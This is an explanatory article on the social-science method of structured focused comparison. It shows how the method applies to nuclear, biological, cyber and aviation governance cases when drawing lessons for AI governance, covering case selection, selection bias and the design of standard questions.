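# Structured focused comparison of technology governance cases

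## What structured focused comparison is and where it came from

Structured focused comparison is a method for learning from a small number of historical cases. The researcher writes one list of general questions, answers all of them for every case, and then compares the answers. Political scientists developed it in the 1970s to study deterrence and other foreign policy problems. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance now use it, or looser versions of it, to learn from how governments dealt with nuclear technology, biotechnology, cyber technology and aviation.

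The standard account is *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005), by the political scientists George and Bennett. A study is structured when the researcher asks the same general questions of every case, so that the information can be compared across cases. George and Bennett borrowed this device from statistical and survey research, where respondents must get the same questions for their answers to be tabulated together. A study is focused when the researcher examines only the aspects of each case that bear on a stated research objective. Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which scholars have treated as an instance of deterrence, coercive diplomacy, crisis management, negotiation, and the influence of domestic politics or personality on leaders' decisions. Each of these topics requires different data, and no single study can cover them all.

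George and Bennett want both requirements met even in a study of one case, because other researchers may add cases later. They also warn that if the questions have no connection to the study's theory and objective, the answers will be easy to compare but explain little.

### Case, class, condition and outcome

A case is one instance of the kind of event or arrangement that the researcher is studying. Gerring, in a book on case-study research, quotes George and Bennett's wording: "an instance of a class of events". The class therefore has to come first. The missile crisis is not yet a case of anything until someone has said whether the subject is deterrence or negotiation. The class of cases is the full set of instances that the researcher wants the chosen cases to represent. The outcome is the result to explain, stated for a given date, and a condition is a feature of a case that may help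 to explain its outcome. (Political scientists often write "dependent variable" for the outcome and "independent variable" for a condition.)

Suppose a researcher wants to know why some international agreements to limit a dangerous chemical hold while others break down. The class is all such agreements, and she picks three as cases. She writes three standard questions, two about conditions and one about the outcome, and records her answers in an answer table with a row for each case and a column for each question.

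| Case | Do outside inspectors visit the factories? (condition) | Does a country lose trade if it leaves? (condition) | Did every member keep to the limit for the first ten years? (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement B | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement C | No | Yes | Yes |

A scoring rule is a written test that determines whether a case gets a "yes" or a "no" on a question. For the first question, the test might be whether inspectors from another country entered at least one factory every year.

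The three agreements show that inspectors neither guaranteed success nor were necessary for it. Agreement B had inspectors and broke down, while Agreement C held without any. An official who knew only Agreement A, which had inspectors and held, could not have learned this and would naturally advise hiring inspectors. The threat of lost trade matches the outcome in all three rows, but three agreements cannot prove that it made the members comply, since some feature that nobody asked about might account for the whole pattern.

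### The complaint about post-war case studies

After the Second World War, many political scientists expected case studies to build up a body of theory, and they wrote many of them on foreign relations, public administration and the politics of particular countries. Individual studies were often instructive, but according to George and Bennett, the author's special interests or the available records determined what each one covered. Two scholars could therefore write about the same sort of event and examine different causes and results. Later researchers with a specific theoretical question often found the earlier work of little value.

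According to George and Bennett, the foreign policy scholar James Rosenau complained in 1968 that most case studies in his field lacked "scientific consciousness" and did not accumulate, however interesting each might be alone. In 1955 Roy Macridis and Bernard Brown had similarly criticised the older literature on comparative politics for not being genuinely comparative, since most of it described one case at a time. Enthusiasm for case studies faded, and they fell into disrepute as a way of developing theory. A 2007 review of *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* still placed the book in a wave of writing that answered the charge that case studies were "impressionistic, unscientific, and noncumulative".

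George and Bennett's remedy starts before any research into the cases. The researcher should name the class of events to be studied and choose cases because they serve a well-defined objective, not merely because they are interesting or well documented. The conditions under study should matter to theory, and policymakers should be able to change some of them.

Keeping to a common structure is harder when several authors share the work. In 1966 Robert Dahl published a collaborative volume on political opposition in Western democracies, with a specialist writing on each country. The chapters had no tight common structure, so Dahl had to draw the findings together himself at the end. For their 1991 volume on the US Senate's ratification of arms control treaties, Michael Krepon and Dan Caldwell gave the contributors guidelines, watched closely whether the chapters followed them, and stepped in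 when a chapter did not.

### From deterrence to a general procedure

Alexander George and Richard Smoke first described the method in print in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), according to *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, Levy's (2008) survey of George's work. Deterrence means persuading an opponent that the losses or risks from an action outweigh its benefits. George and Smoke thought existing deterrence theory was too abstract and too little informed by history. They drew up questions that a theory of deterrence ought to answer and used them to examine eleven episodes, from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

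The comparison showed that deterrence had failed in different ways, each with its own explanation, which a simple count of successes and failures would have hidden. Sometimes the challenger judged the defender's commitment to be weak and acted at once, presenting a fait accompli. In other cases the commitment was ambiguous, and the challenger made a limited, reversible probe to force the defender to clarify it. Even when the commitment was clear, a challenger might apply controlled pressure, believing it could wear the commitment down. The study won the Bancroft Prize, an award for historical writing, in 1975.

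One drawback, however, is that none of its eleven cases was an unambiguous success for deterrence. Levy does not consider this a serious problem for a study that classifies failures, but he says it would be one if George and Smoke had mainly wanted to test hypotheses about when deterrence works. His point applies to any comparison that contains only failures or only successes. Such a comparison can reveal several paths to one result, but it gives little basis for saying which conditions distinguish that result from its opposite.

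George then devoted a 1979 chapter, "Case Studies and Theory Development: The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison", to the procedure itself. Ten years later, replying to Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal's criticism of comparative case studies, George and Smoke cited that chapter as part of their steady effort since 1974 to raise standards and spell out procedures. The 2005 book keeps the three phases introduced in the deterrence study. The first phase, design, has five tasks.

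- Phase one, design:
  1. State the problem and the research objective.
  2. Specify the outcome to explain and the conditions that may explain it.
  3. Select the cases.
  4. Decide how to describe the differences between cases, for instance whether "success" and "failure" are enough or whether failure comes in several types.
  5. Write the general questions, which fix the data that the researcher must collect on every case.
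- Phase two, carrying out the case studies: answer the questions for each case and explain its outcome.
- Phase three, drawing conclusions: work out what the answers imply for the research objective.

George and Bennett call the research objective the most important decision because it constrains the other four design tasks, but they expect a researcher to go back and revise. The researcher may need to know something about a variety of cases before settling the design, and may discover a serious flaw only in phase two or three. If so, they advise the researcher to consider stopping and redesigning the study, even if this means doing some of the cases again.

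### Why the method matters for AI governance

Alongside their scholarly aim, George and Bennett say they wanted to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single historical analogy when facing a new case.

People who work on AI governance have good reason to look at history, because many of the harms that worry them have not happened, or have happened only on a small scale, which leaves little direct evidence about which rules would work. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) attributed this problem to the immaturity of the science behind modern AI, including the science of evaluating it. They therefore counted historical comparisons and simulations as evidence alongside observed harms. From the early internet they concluded that early design choices persist; from consumer products, above all tobacco,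 that consumers suffer when companies drown out independent research; and from the energy industry that outsiders should check what an industry says about its own risks. They cautioned that no two episodes of technological change are entirely parallel. Because they did not ask a shared list of questions about every case, a reader cannot tell whether the lesson from tobacco also holds for the internet.

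Nuclear technology has drawn far more attention than the rest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some examine a single nuclear episode in detail, while others compare nuclear governance with other fields, including a 2017 comparison of nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. Outside the research literature, the nuclear analogy more often appears without other comparisons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested one modelled on the US nuclear safety regulator. By September 2026, Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the director of the CIA had also drawn nuclear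 comparisons, according to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of an analysis in *Foreign Affairs*. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), a podcast episode from the following month, discusses why leading figures in AI so often favour this comparison.

Two commentaries from 2026 show what can go wrong. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, pointed out that the IAEA, founded in 1957, has a standing technical presence inside nuclear facilities, and concluded that the UN could likewise examine the laboratories that build AI. Two months later, Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* started from nuclear accidents, which happened even though states had developed the technology themselves, making control simpler. The article took this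 to suggest that neither regulation nor international cooperation would do much for AI safety.

Both commentators can point to real events. Nuclear history includes a working inspectorate, a failed plan for international control, an arms race and a series of accidents, so the choice of episode largely determines the lesson. Asking the same question of every case removes some of that freedom. If one asks "Who owned the dangerous facilities when the first rules came into force?" of both nuclear power and biotechnology, where companies and universities do much of the work, one can examine the role of state ownership instead of only asserting it from the nuclear case. The same applies to the other differences that critics of the analogy list. The analysis that Digi24 summarised stressed that inspectors can track and count nuclear materials, whereas anyone who holds an AI model can copy it. Whether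 that difference makes inspection unworkable depends partly on how rules have fared for other things that are easy to copy, and nuclear history provides little evidence about that. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argued that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists offered the more constructive advice to study attempts at control in other domains as well.

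Hatz defends the nuclear comparison against its critics, and part of the defence is persuasive. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic rivalry and examples of failed approaches to avoid. It also makes ambitious proposals thinkable because serious people once made them. None of these uses requires AI to resemble the bomb closely. The defence is weaker when someone uses nuclear history to predict which arrangement will work, because prediction requires more than one case. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote a history of early attempts at international nuclear control with AI in mind, acknowledge the limits of reasoning from a single case.

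Some researchers on AI governance now follow George and Bennett's procedure explicitly. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) asked six questions about each of six arrangements, including the European Union's AI Act, the US regulation of medical devices that use AI, the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies and, as an analogy, the IAEA. One question was whether people affected by a decision keep effective means of contesting it. Rost wrote out the indicators for each rating on a scale from "strong" to "failing", so other researchers could dispute any of the 36 ratings individually. Public justification and the power to contest decisions came under strain more consistently than the capacity to correct or halt an AI system. But the arrangements that covered the most capable AI also tended to have the weakest institutions, and with only six cases Rost could not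 tell whether AI capability or institutional weakness accounted for the strain. He offered the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test.

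## Setting the research question and choosing the cases

The researcher chooses the objective and the cases before answering any question, and these choices determine much of what a comparison can find. Rost could not separate AI capability from weak institutions because of the six arrangements he had picked, and more careful rating would not have helped.

### From a topic to a research objective

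George and Bennett distinguish six kinds of research objective. They took five of them from Arend Lijphart and Harry Eckstein, political scientists who wrote on case studies in the 1970s. An example technology question for each kind follows in brackets.

- A descriptive study gives a good account of one case and leaves theory to others. (How did IAEA inspectors work in their first ten years?)
- A disciplined configurative study explains an important case with an established theory. (Can bargaining theory explain why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control?)
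- A heuristic study looks for conditions and causes that existing theory has missed, often in a case that turned out differently from what theory predicted. (Why did South Africa dismantle nuclear bombs that it had already built?)
- A theory-testing study checks whether a theory holds, and under which conditions. (Do states cheat less on treaties that send inspectors?)
- A plausibility probe is a small preliminary study of an untried idea, to see whether it deserves a more laborious test. (Is there any sign that governments fix safety problems faster when auditors publish them?)
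- A building-block study examines one subtype of a wider phenomenon, so that other researchers can add the remaining subtypes. (When do weapons bans without inspectors hold?)

George and Bennett want researchers to state which kind of study they are doing, because a pattern that is a fair result for a heuristic study is only a starting point for a theory test. They also rule out testing a theory on the data that suggested it. Someone who concludes from the history of the IAEA that inspectors deter cheating cannot then count the same evidence as confirmation. She needs another case, or evidence from the IAEA's history that she had not yet looked at.

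"What can we learn from nuclear?" is too vague to be a research objective because it names a field of history but no class of cases and no outcome to explain. Almost any answer fits it, as the two commentators showed by drawing opposite lessons from nuclear history. George and Bennett's checklist for turning a topic into an objective covers what class of events the cases belong to, whether the outcome varies or stays the same, which theory is at stake, and whether that theory is precise enough to make predictions. One question that meets these criteria is "Among treaties that limit weapons, do members cheat less in the first twenty years if inspectors may visit their sites?" The cases would come from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. Widespread cheating under a treaty with inspectors would count against the idea that inspections reduce cheating.

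First attempts at a research question are usually too broad. George and Bennett advise against trying to explain all military interventions in one study, for example, and suggest choosing a subclass such as protracted interventions. The resulting generalisations cover fewer cases, but they are more precise and more likely to be true of those cases. "Technology governance" is at least as broad a category as "military intervention". It includes patent offices, crash tests and the ban on blinding laser weapons, and one explanation is unlikely to fit them all.

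### What counts as one case

The unit of comparison is what the researcher counts as one case, which could be a whole technology, a treaty, a regulator or an episode. Researchers who use nuclear history have chosen very different units. In the literature that Hatz reviewed, "nuclear" can mean the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb, the failed negotiations after the war, Cold War deterrence, the IAEA, arms control treaties, or the domestic regulation of power stations. The table compares five of these possible units on one question.

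| Unit | What it was | Did it keep other states from getting the bomb? |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A secret wartime programme to build a weapon | No. Soviet spies worked inside it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Baruch Plan | A proposal for international control | It never took effect |
| IAEA safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections of civilian nuclear material | Mostly, although North Korea joined the treaty, left it and built a bomb |
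| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 | A deal between two states to destroy a type of missile | The question does not fit, since both parties already had the bomb |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A national regulator of power stations and nuclear materials | This is not its main task, which is safety |

Whether nuclear governance "worked" can therefore be answered with a no, a mostly, or a blank, depending on the row. The last two rows show a different problem. When a question makes no sense for some of the cases, the cases probably do not belong to one class, and the researcher has to change the question or the unit before going on. A comparison of whole technologies hides this problem because it has to combine the five rows into a single entry for "nuclear".

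How researchers define a case also affects how many cases they have. Nuclear technology is one case if they study it as a whole, but several if they study each attempt to control it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, compare the failed Baruch Plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty and argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. King, Keohane and Verba (1994), in *Determining What to Observe*, a chapter of their textbook on research design, recommend this kind of subdivision whenever the event of interest is nearly unique. The drawback is that cases drawn from one history share governments, experts and memories.

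Researchers studying AI have another reason to state the unit. Hatz found that early studies focused on the 1940s, while more recent ones often draw on the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later arms control. She suggests that, because AI is developing so quickly, the most relevant part of nuclear history may change faster than scholars can study it.

### Designs for choosing cases

With the class and the unit fixed, the researcher can look for cases whose similarities and differences will tell her something.

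**Most similar cases** are alike in everything except one condition, which may therefore explain a difference in outcome. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention come fairly close. Each bans a whole category of weapon, and nearly every state has joined both, but only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate. If cheating turned out to be rarer under the chemical treaty, inspection would be the obvious explanation, but there would be others. The Cold War ended between the biological treaty of 1972 and the chemical treaty of 1993. Germs also multiply, so a cheat can start with a small sample, while a militarily useful stock of nerve agent requires tonnes of ingredients. According to Valenzuela's *Macro Comparisons Without the Pitfalls* (1997), Juan Linz and Amando de Miguel stressed in a 1966 paper on Spain that cases within one country are convenient to compare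 because they share national institutions and much of their history. Two American regulators, for example, share a legislature and a legal system.

**Least similar cases** share an outcome but differ in nearly everything else, so a condition they have in common becomes a candidate cause. Jet airliners and nuclear reactors have little in common, yet safety improved in both industries, and both have systems for reporting and investigating incidents. Those systems may have contributed, but both industries also have strong national regulators and accidents that make headlines, and either fact might explain the improvement equally well. Collier (1993), in *The Comparative Method*, matches the least similar design to John Stuart Mill's method of agreement and the most similar design to his method of difference.

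**Before-and-after comparison** splits one case in two at a sudden change. George and Bennett say it is often the most readily available version of the most similar design, because the country, industry and technology stay largely the same. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded an institute whose staff inspect member companies' nuclear plants. A researcher could compare the plants' safety records from the decade before with those from the decade after. But the federal regulator tightened its own rules in the same years. This is the usual weakness of the design, since an event big enough to change one condition tends to change others too.

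**Most likely and least likely cases** are used to test theories. A most likely case is one where the theory should succeed if it succeeds anywhere, so failure there is unusually strong evidence against it. For example, the 1946 negotiations over atomic weapons are a most likely case for the claim that great powers will accept strict international control of a technology once its danger is plain to all. Hiroshima had shown the danger, and influential people were seriously considering giving up the American monopoly, but the negotiations failed.

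A least likely case is one where a theory would be expected to fail, so its success there is strong evidence for it. George and Bennett praise Scott Sagan's study of accidents with American nuclear weapons, which tested two theories of hazardous technology against each other. Normal accidents theory holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. High reliability theory holds that well-run organisations can avoid them. The armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and no weapon had detonated by accident, so this was a least likely case for normal accidents theory. Sagan nevertheless found a long record of near misses. Neither theory had addressed nuclear weapons or ruled out a serious accident, so to get a clear test he looked for points on which they disagreed, such as precautions that should promote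 safety under one theory and reduce it under the other.

Researchers do not always choose cases this methodically. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, reports a common complaint that the textbook guidelines are impossibly difficult to follow, and says that scholars quite often admit to picking cases for practical reasons and constructing the comparison afterwards. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, thought that case selection had received relatively little attention since the 1970s, apart from the debate on sample bias. It deserves more attention, since Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found in simulations, where the true causal effect is known in advance, that selection rules differ strongly in how reliably they lead to valid conclusions.

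Random selection, the standard protection against bias in large surveys, does not help when there are only a few cases. King, Keohane and Verba give the example of a researcher who can study only two of three cases, whose outcomes are high, medium and low. A random draw has a two-in-three chance of including the medium case, which tilts the pair towards one end. Deliberately choosing the high and low cases avoids this.

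### Selection bias and cases that share an outcome

Selection bias is error that arises because the way cases were chosen is related to their outcomes. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, illustrate it with a scatter of invented cases scored on one condition and one outcome. Over the full range, each extra point on the condition goes with 0.77 extra points on the outcome. When they keep only cases with an outcome of 120 or more, on an axis that runs to 200, the figure falls to 0.18. The condition seems to matter less because a case that scores low on it can reach 120 only if something else raised its outcome, and the selection drops the other low-scoring cases.

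The same thing can happen with treaties. Suppose that inspection helps agreements last, and that a researcher studies only agreements that lasted. Something else will have held the uninspected ones together, perhaps a strong common interest or a dominant ally. She will see these uninspected agreements doing well and conclude that inspection hardly matters. Collier and Mahoney argue that studying each case closely does not solve this problem. It may well reveal the common interest or the ally, but the sample will still be unrepresentative. They add that such a researcher is then also prone to present these special causes as the explanation for agreements in general.

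Political scientists have argued over whether a study is worth doing if every case has the same outcome. King, Keohane and Verba say that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about causes from such cases without looking at others where the outcome differed. Geddes explains why in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). If two fast-growing countries share a feature, the researcher has only half the information she needs, because slow-growing countries may have it too.

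Geddes's main example is the belief that suppressing trade unions helps poor countries to grow. Scholars had reached this view by studying a few fast-growing countries, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, all of which controlled labour tightly. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with economic growth between 1960 and 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, with a slight tendency for more repressive countries to grow more slowly.

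Collier and Mahoney accept much of the warning but think it conflates two problems. Selection bias distorts the measured strength of a relationship. When the outcome does not vary, there is no relationship to measure, but the research may still be useful in other ways. The researcher can rule out proposed necessary conditions. For example, if a ban held without inspectors, then inspectors are not necessary for a ban to hold. She may discover new possible causes that others can test on a wider set of cases. She can also reason about what would have happened if one condition had been different.

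They are also sceptical of Geddes's example. Selecting only fast-growing countries should make a real relationship look weaker, yet in her data the relationship was stronger among those countries. They suspect that her samples left out relevant countries, misclassified others, and perhaps mixed countries in which growth had different causes.

The two sides disagree less than the quotation suggests. King, Keohane and Verba allow that a study whose cases all have the same outcome can be informative as part of a larger research programme, and Collier and Mahoney say that building contrasting cases into the design is generally productive. Both positions imply that a history of failed attempts to control technology can show designers of AI rules ways to fail, but not which precautions prevent failure.

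Whether a study has a single outcome also depends on how the researcher defines that outcome. Collier and Mahoney, much like Levy, see variation in George and Smoke's deterrence failures because the form of failure differed. They add that George and Smoke in places went too far in claiming that these failures show the general theory of deterrence is wrong.

### Hazards in the history of technology

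Researchers tend to overlook obscure cases in favor of famous ones. Many people can say something about the Manhattan Project, but few can about the Environmental Modification Convention of 1977, which bans the military use of techniques that change the weather or set off earthquakes. Fame usually comes from a crisis, a disaster or a quarrel between great powers, all of which are related to how the rules fared. Few people write memoirs about a ban that states quietly keep. King, Keohane and Verba describe a similar problem in the study of American presidents, where available records overrepresent decisions in which the president took little part, because the most secret meetings were probably the ones that involved him most. Their remedy for thin coverage, which also suits technology, is to supplement detailed studies with several short ones based on other people's work and check whether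 the pattern holds. To do this, the researcher needs a list of the whole class, including its obscure members, before choosing cases.

Technologies that nobody tried to govern do not appear on such a list. King, Keohane and Verba call this selection bias induced by the world, and it remains even if the researcher studies every recorded case. They cite Charles Tilly's work on the formation of European states. Europe had some five hundred largely independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900, so a historian who explains state-building from France and England is studying only states that survived. Governments likewise tend to negotiate where agreement looks possible. Armed drones have spread without any treaty devoted to limiting them, so they will be missing from any table of treaties and their results. If states make rules mainly where they already want restraint, the success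 rate of existing rules overstates their effect and is a poor guide to what would happen with a technology that states are eager to use.

One case may also be modelled on another. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has enforced the chemical weapons ban since 1997, was modelled on the IAEA. Both have permanent inspectors and rely on members to declare what they hold. If both arrangements work, they are not two independent successes for inspection, since the OPCW's designers chose inspectors partly because the IAEA already had them. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who asked in the 1880s how many societies in a large comparison had borrowed their marriage customs rather than invented them.

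When one institution is modelled on another, as the OPCW was on the IAEA, comparing them is informative mainly where they differ. Any OPCW member may demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member state. The IAEA's ordinary safeguards include no equivalent power, and no OPCW member has ever used it. A researcher who includes both organisations can ask why, but she cannot treat them as independent evidence for the same design. This matters for AI because the IAEA is so often the proposed model, and an AI inspectorate built on that model would inherit the assumptions of both organisations.

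### Four arrangements for the running example

The worked example in the following sections has a heuristic objective: to find features of an arrangement that may explain whether states keep its rules. The class is *international arrangements that ask states to keep rules on a technology whose misuse or failure can harm others*. The unit of comparison is one arrangement. The Manhattan Project is therefore not a case, since it was a national programme, and neither is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Baruch Plan drops out because it never asked any state to keep a rule. "Ask" lets in rules that are not legally binding. The four cases are:

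- the safeguards that the IAEA applies under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons
- the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons and has no inspectorate
- the norms for state behaviour in cyberspace that a group of government experts agreed at the United Nations in 2015, which are voluntary
- the safety oversight audits of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, which examine how well governments supervise their airlines and airports.

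These four cases come from the fields that AI researchers most often consult, and each has left enough records for a reader to check the answers. Those are practical reasons of the sort that Gisselquist describes. A better reason is that the arrangements differ in legal force and in how compliance is checked. Their outcomes seem to differ too, from the Soviet Union's secret germ-weapons programme to the rise in governments' scores on ICAO's audits. The OPCW belongs to the same class but is excluded because, with the IAEA already included, it would add less than a full case.

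George and Bennett point out that one study can contain several kinds of comparison, as this one does. The nuclear and biological treaties are the most similar pair. Both came out of disarmament talks in Geneva within a few years of each other, and nearly all states have joined both, but only the nuclear treaty has inspectors. The two cases are partly dependent, since many of the same governments negotiated both treaties. Aviation is the least similar to both.

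Aviation safety may not belong in this comparison. A state may gain from secretly building a weapon, but it gains little from unsafe aircraft, and a state that fails an aviation audit usually lacks money or trained staff. Outside checks may therefore detect concealed violations under a weapons treaty but show a willing government what to fix in aviation. Collier and Mahoney argue that researchers who compare a few cases should not be expected to cover contexts where causes probably work differently, even if a narrower set brings some selection bias. They apply this standard to Geddes's criticism of Theda Skocpol's book on social revolutions. Geddes found that Skocpol's argument failed in Latin American countries, but Skocpol had limited it to wealthy agrarian states without a colonial past. By the same reasoning, a critic could say that an argument about weapons treaties should not be tested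 on aviation.

One reason to include aviation is that AI can do harm through accident as well as deliberate misuse, and a class made up only of weapons rules would not cover accidents. Most governments want their own aircraft to be safe, so aviation is also the only one of the four cases that shows how outside checking works when the incentive to cheat is weak. Without it, a researcher might credit or blame inspection for results that depend on what states stand to gain. Hatz lists ICAO among the precedents that writers on international AI institutions already use, usually alongside the IAEA, so researchers are making this comparison whether or not it is sound.

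The example keeps aviation, provided that the researcher checks each pattern in the finished table with and without the ICAO row. A pattern that appears only when aviation is included may reflect the difference between accidents and weapons, and the researcher should report that possibility.

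## Writing the standard questions about actors, verification, incentives and outcomes

After choosing the four arrangements, the researcher writes the questions she will ask about each one. Problems caused by careless wording are hard to see later, because she can fill in the answer table even when a question is bad.

### What makes a question usable

Each question has to make sense for every case in the class. George and Bennett advise against terms so specific that they suit only one case. An easy check is to try each draft question on the case it is least likely to fit, here the cyber norms, which have no inspectors, formal membership or legal force. "Which states accepted the rules?" works for all four arrangements, but "How many states ratified it?" does not, because states don't ratify voluntary norms. The researcher can still record what is peculiar to a case alongside the common answers.

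George had written a question set of this kind in 1969, with ten questions about a political leader's beliefs, including whether political life is essentially harmony or conflict and what role chance plays in human affairs. A researcher can ask them about any leader and infer the answers from suitable documents. Many later studies did so, sometimes with slight changes to the questions, and George and Bennett say that this made the results easier to compare and accumulate.

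George's ten questions are open-ended. A small comparison also needs answer categories, and yes or no is often a poor choice. The International Environmental Agreements (IEA) Database Project coded 172 agreements and found provisions on exchanging information in 157 of them. A question answered "yes" 91 per cent of the time does little to distinguish one agreement from another. The categories should instead distinguish among the "yes" answers, such as by whether members only report on themselves or let outsiders look. They should also separate "no" from missing evidence, because records of secret weapons work are often thin.

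Every question should also serve the research objective, because adding questions that are merely interesting makes it more likely that some answers will match the outcome by chance. Suppose that coin tosses decided all the answers in a table of four cases with yes-or-no questions. Any one condition would then match the outcome in all four cases, or be its exact opposite, one time in eight. The chance that at least one condition lines up perfectly is 55 per cent with six conditions and 98 per cent with thirty. Real answers are not coin tosses, but a researcher who asks thirty questions about four cases should expect to find a perfect pattern whether or not it means anything.

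### Why success and failure are too few answers

The three types of deterrence failure that George and Smoke found call for different remedies. Where the commitment looked weak, the defender needed to show more resolve beforehand. Where it was ambiguous, as in Levy's example of the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961, the defender needed to state more clearly what it would resist. A clearer statement would have changed little in the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, a case of controlled pressure, because the Soviet Union understood the American commitment and was taking advantage of the city's position deep inside Soviet-held territory. A table that recorded all three as "failure" would lead readers to look for a single remedy.

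The blockade does not fit "failure" neatly either. Levy points out that American deterrence failed to prevent the Soviet challenge but kept it from becoming a military confrontation. In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) noted that George and Smoke scored the blockade as a failure, while the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett scored it as a success. Both scores are defensible because nobody had specified which threat was being scored.

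Lebow and Stein disagreed with Huth and Russett about how often a threat made during a crisis deters an attack on a third country. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, reports that the two pairs shared a definition of success but reached very different counts. Huth and Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises, while Lebow and Stein accepted only ten of the cases as genuine tests of deterrence, and at most two of those as successes. Huth and Russett took visible behaviour, such as official statements and troop movements, as evidence that a state was considering force. Lebow and Stein wanted documents and historical context showing that it seriously intended to attack. Huth and Russett replied that judging intentions properly would require operational rules "independent of the known outcomes", which Lebow and Stein had not supplied.

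Fearon thinks that better coding alone would not have settled the matter. A state that challenges despite expecting resistance is usually highly motivated, so threats made in a crisis may fail most often where they are most believable. Lebow and Stein would have raised the failure rate by dropping the cases with less believable threats. Fearon also argues that the underlying theory could not yield clear coding criteria because it neglected crisis bargaining, in which threats signal which settlements a state would accept. Researchers therefore need a clear concept before a scoring rule can help them apply it consistently across cases.

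The number of categories to use depends on the study's purpose. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presents a data set covering 1895 to 1985 that adds compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. George and Bennett describe a trade-off between simplicity and richness, and they warn against choosing before looking at how the cases differ. Conditions may need to be split into categories as much as outcomes do. In a study of coercive diplomacy, which uses threats to make an opponent stop or undo something, George and his co-authors distinguished explicit ultimatums, tacit ultimatums, gradual increases in pressure, and demands made without a threat or deadline. These can have different effects, which a single category would have hidden.

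### The eight questions

The running example uses the eight questions below. A party is any state that has accepted the rules by treaty or voluntary commitment.

| Subject | Standard question |
|---|---|
| Actors | 1. Who could develop the technology when the arrangement began, and which of them joined? |
| Actors | 2. Who wrote the rules, and who could block them? |
| Verification | 3. What checks did the rules provide, and who carried them out? |
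| Verification | 4. When a rule was broken, who found out, and how long after? |
| Incentives | 5. What did a party gain by joining and lose by staying out? |
| Incentives | 6. What could a party gain by secretly breaking the rules, and what followed when one was caught? |
| Outcomes | 7. Did parties keep the rules, at two stated dates? |
| Outcomes | 8. What would probably have happened without the arrangement? |

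Most of these questions have two parts. Survey designers normally avoid two-part questions because a respondent may want to answer each part differently. Here the researcher answers the questions and records each part separately within the cell.

Question 1 is included because a long list of members can be misleading. Almost every state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. In *International Regimes Database (IRD)*, a questionnaire for describing international arrangements, Breitmeier, Marc Levy and colleagues (1996) tell coders to count an actor as important whether or not it is a member, since an outsider may be a major cause of the problem. Question 2 helps to explain the content of the rules. Weak checks that look like an oversight may have been a condition of one government's consent. If that government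 also planned to cheat, the weak checks and the cheating have a common cause, and the researcher should be slow to say that one produced the other.

Question 3 covers the design of the checks and question 4 their performance. Inspectors may work for years without finding a violation that a defector later reveals. Question 4 therefore allows for discoveries by anyone, so the table can include spies, journalists and former employees as well as official inspectors.

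Questions 5 and 6 cover reasons other than inspection for keeping rules. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, parties restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a government could have joined just to avoid the restrictions. Breitmeier and colleagues also ask coders whether there was an incentive to disobey the rules. The second half of question 6 covers what happened after a violation was discovered, since a treaty may provide for penalties that its members never impose.

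Question 7 covers the outcome to explain. It needs an answer at each of two dates because an arrangement can weaken or recover, much as George and Smoke found that deterrence usually failed in stages. Breitmeier and colleagues handle change by asking coders for separate answers before and after a "watershed", such as a major change in the leading actors. That suits a long history of one arrangement, but for four short histories, dates set in advance are simpler and leave less room to choose a flattering moment.

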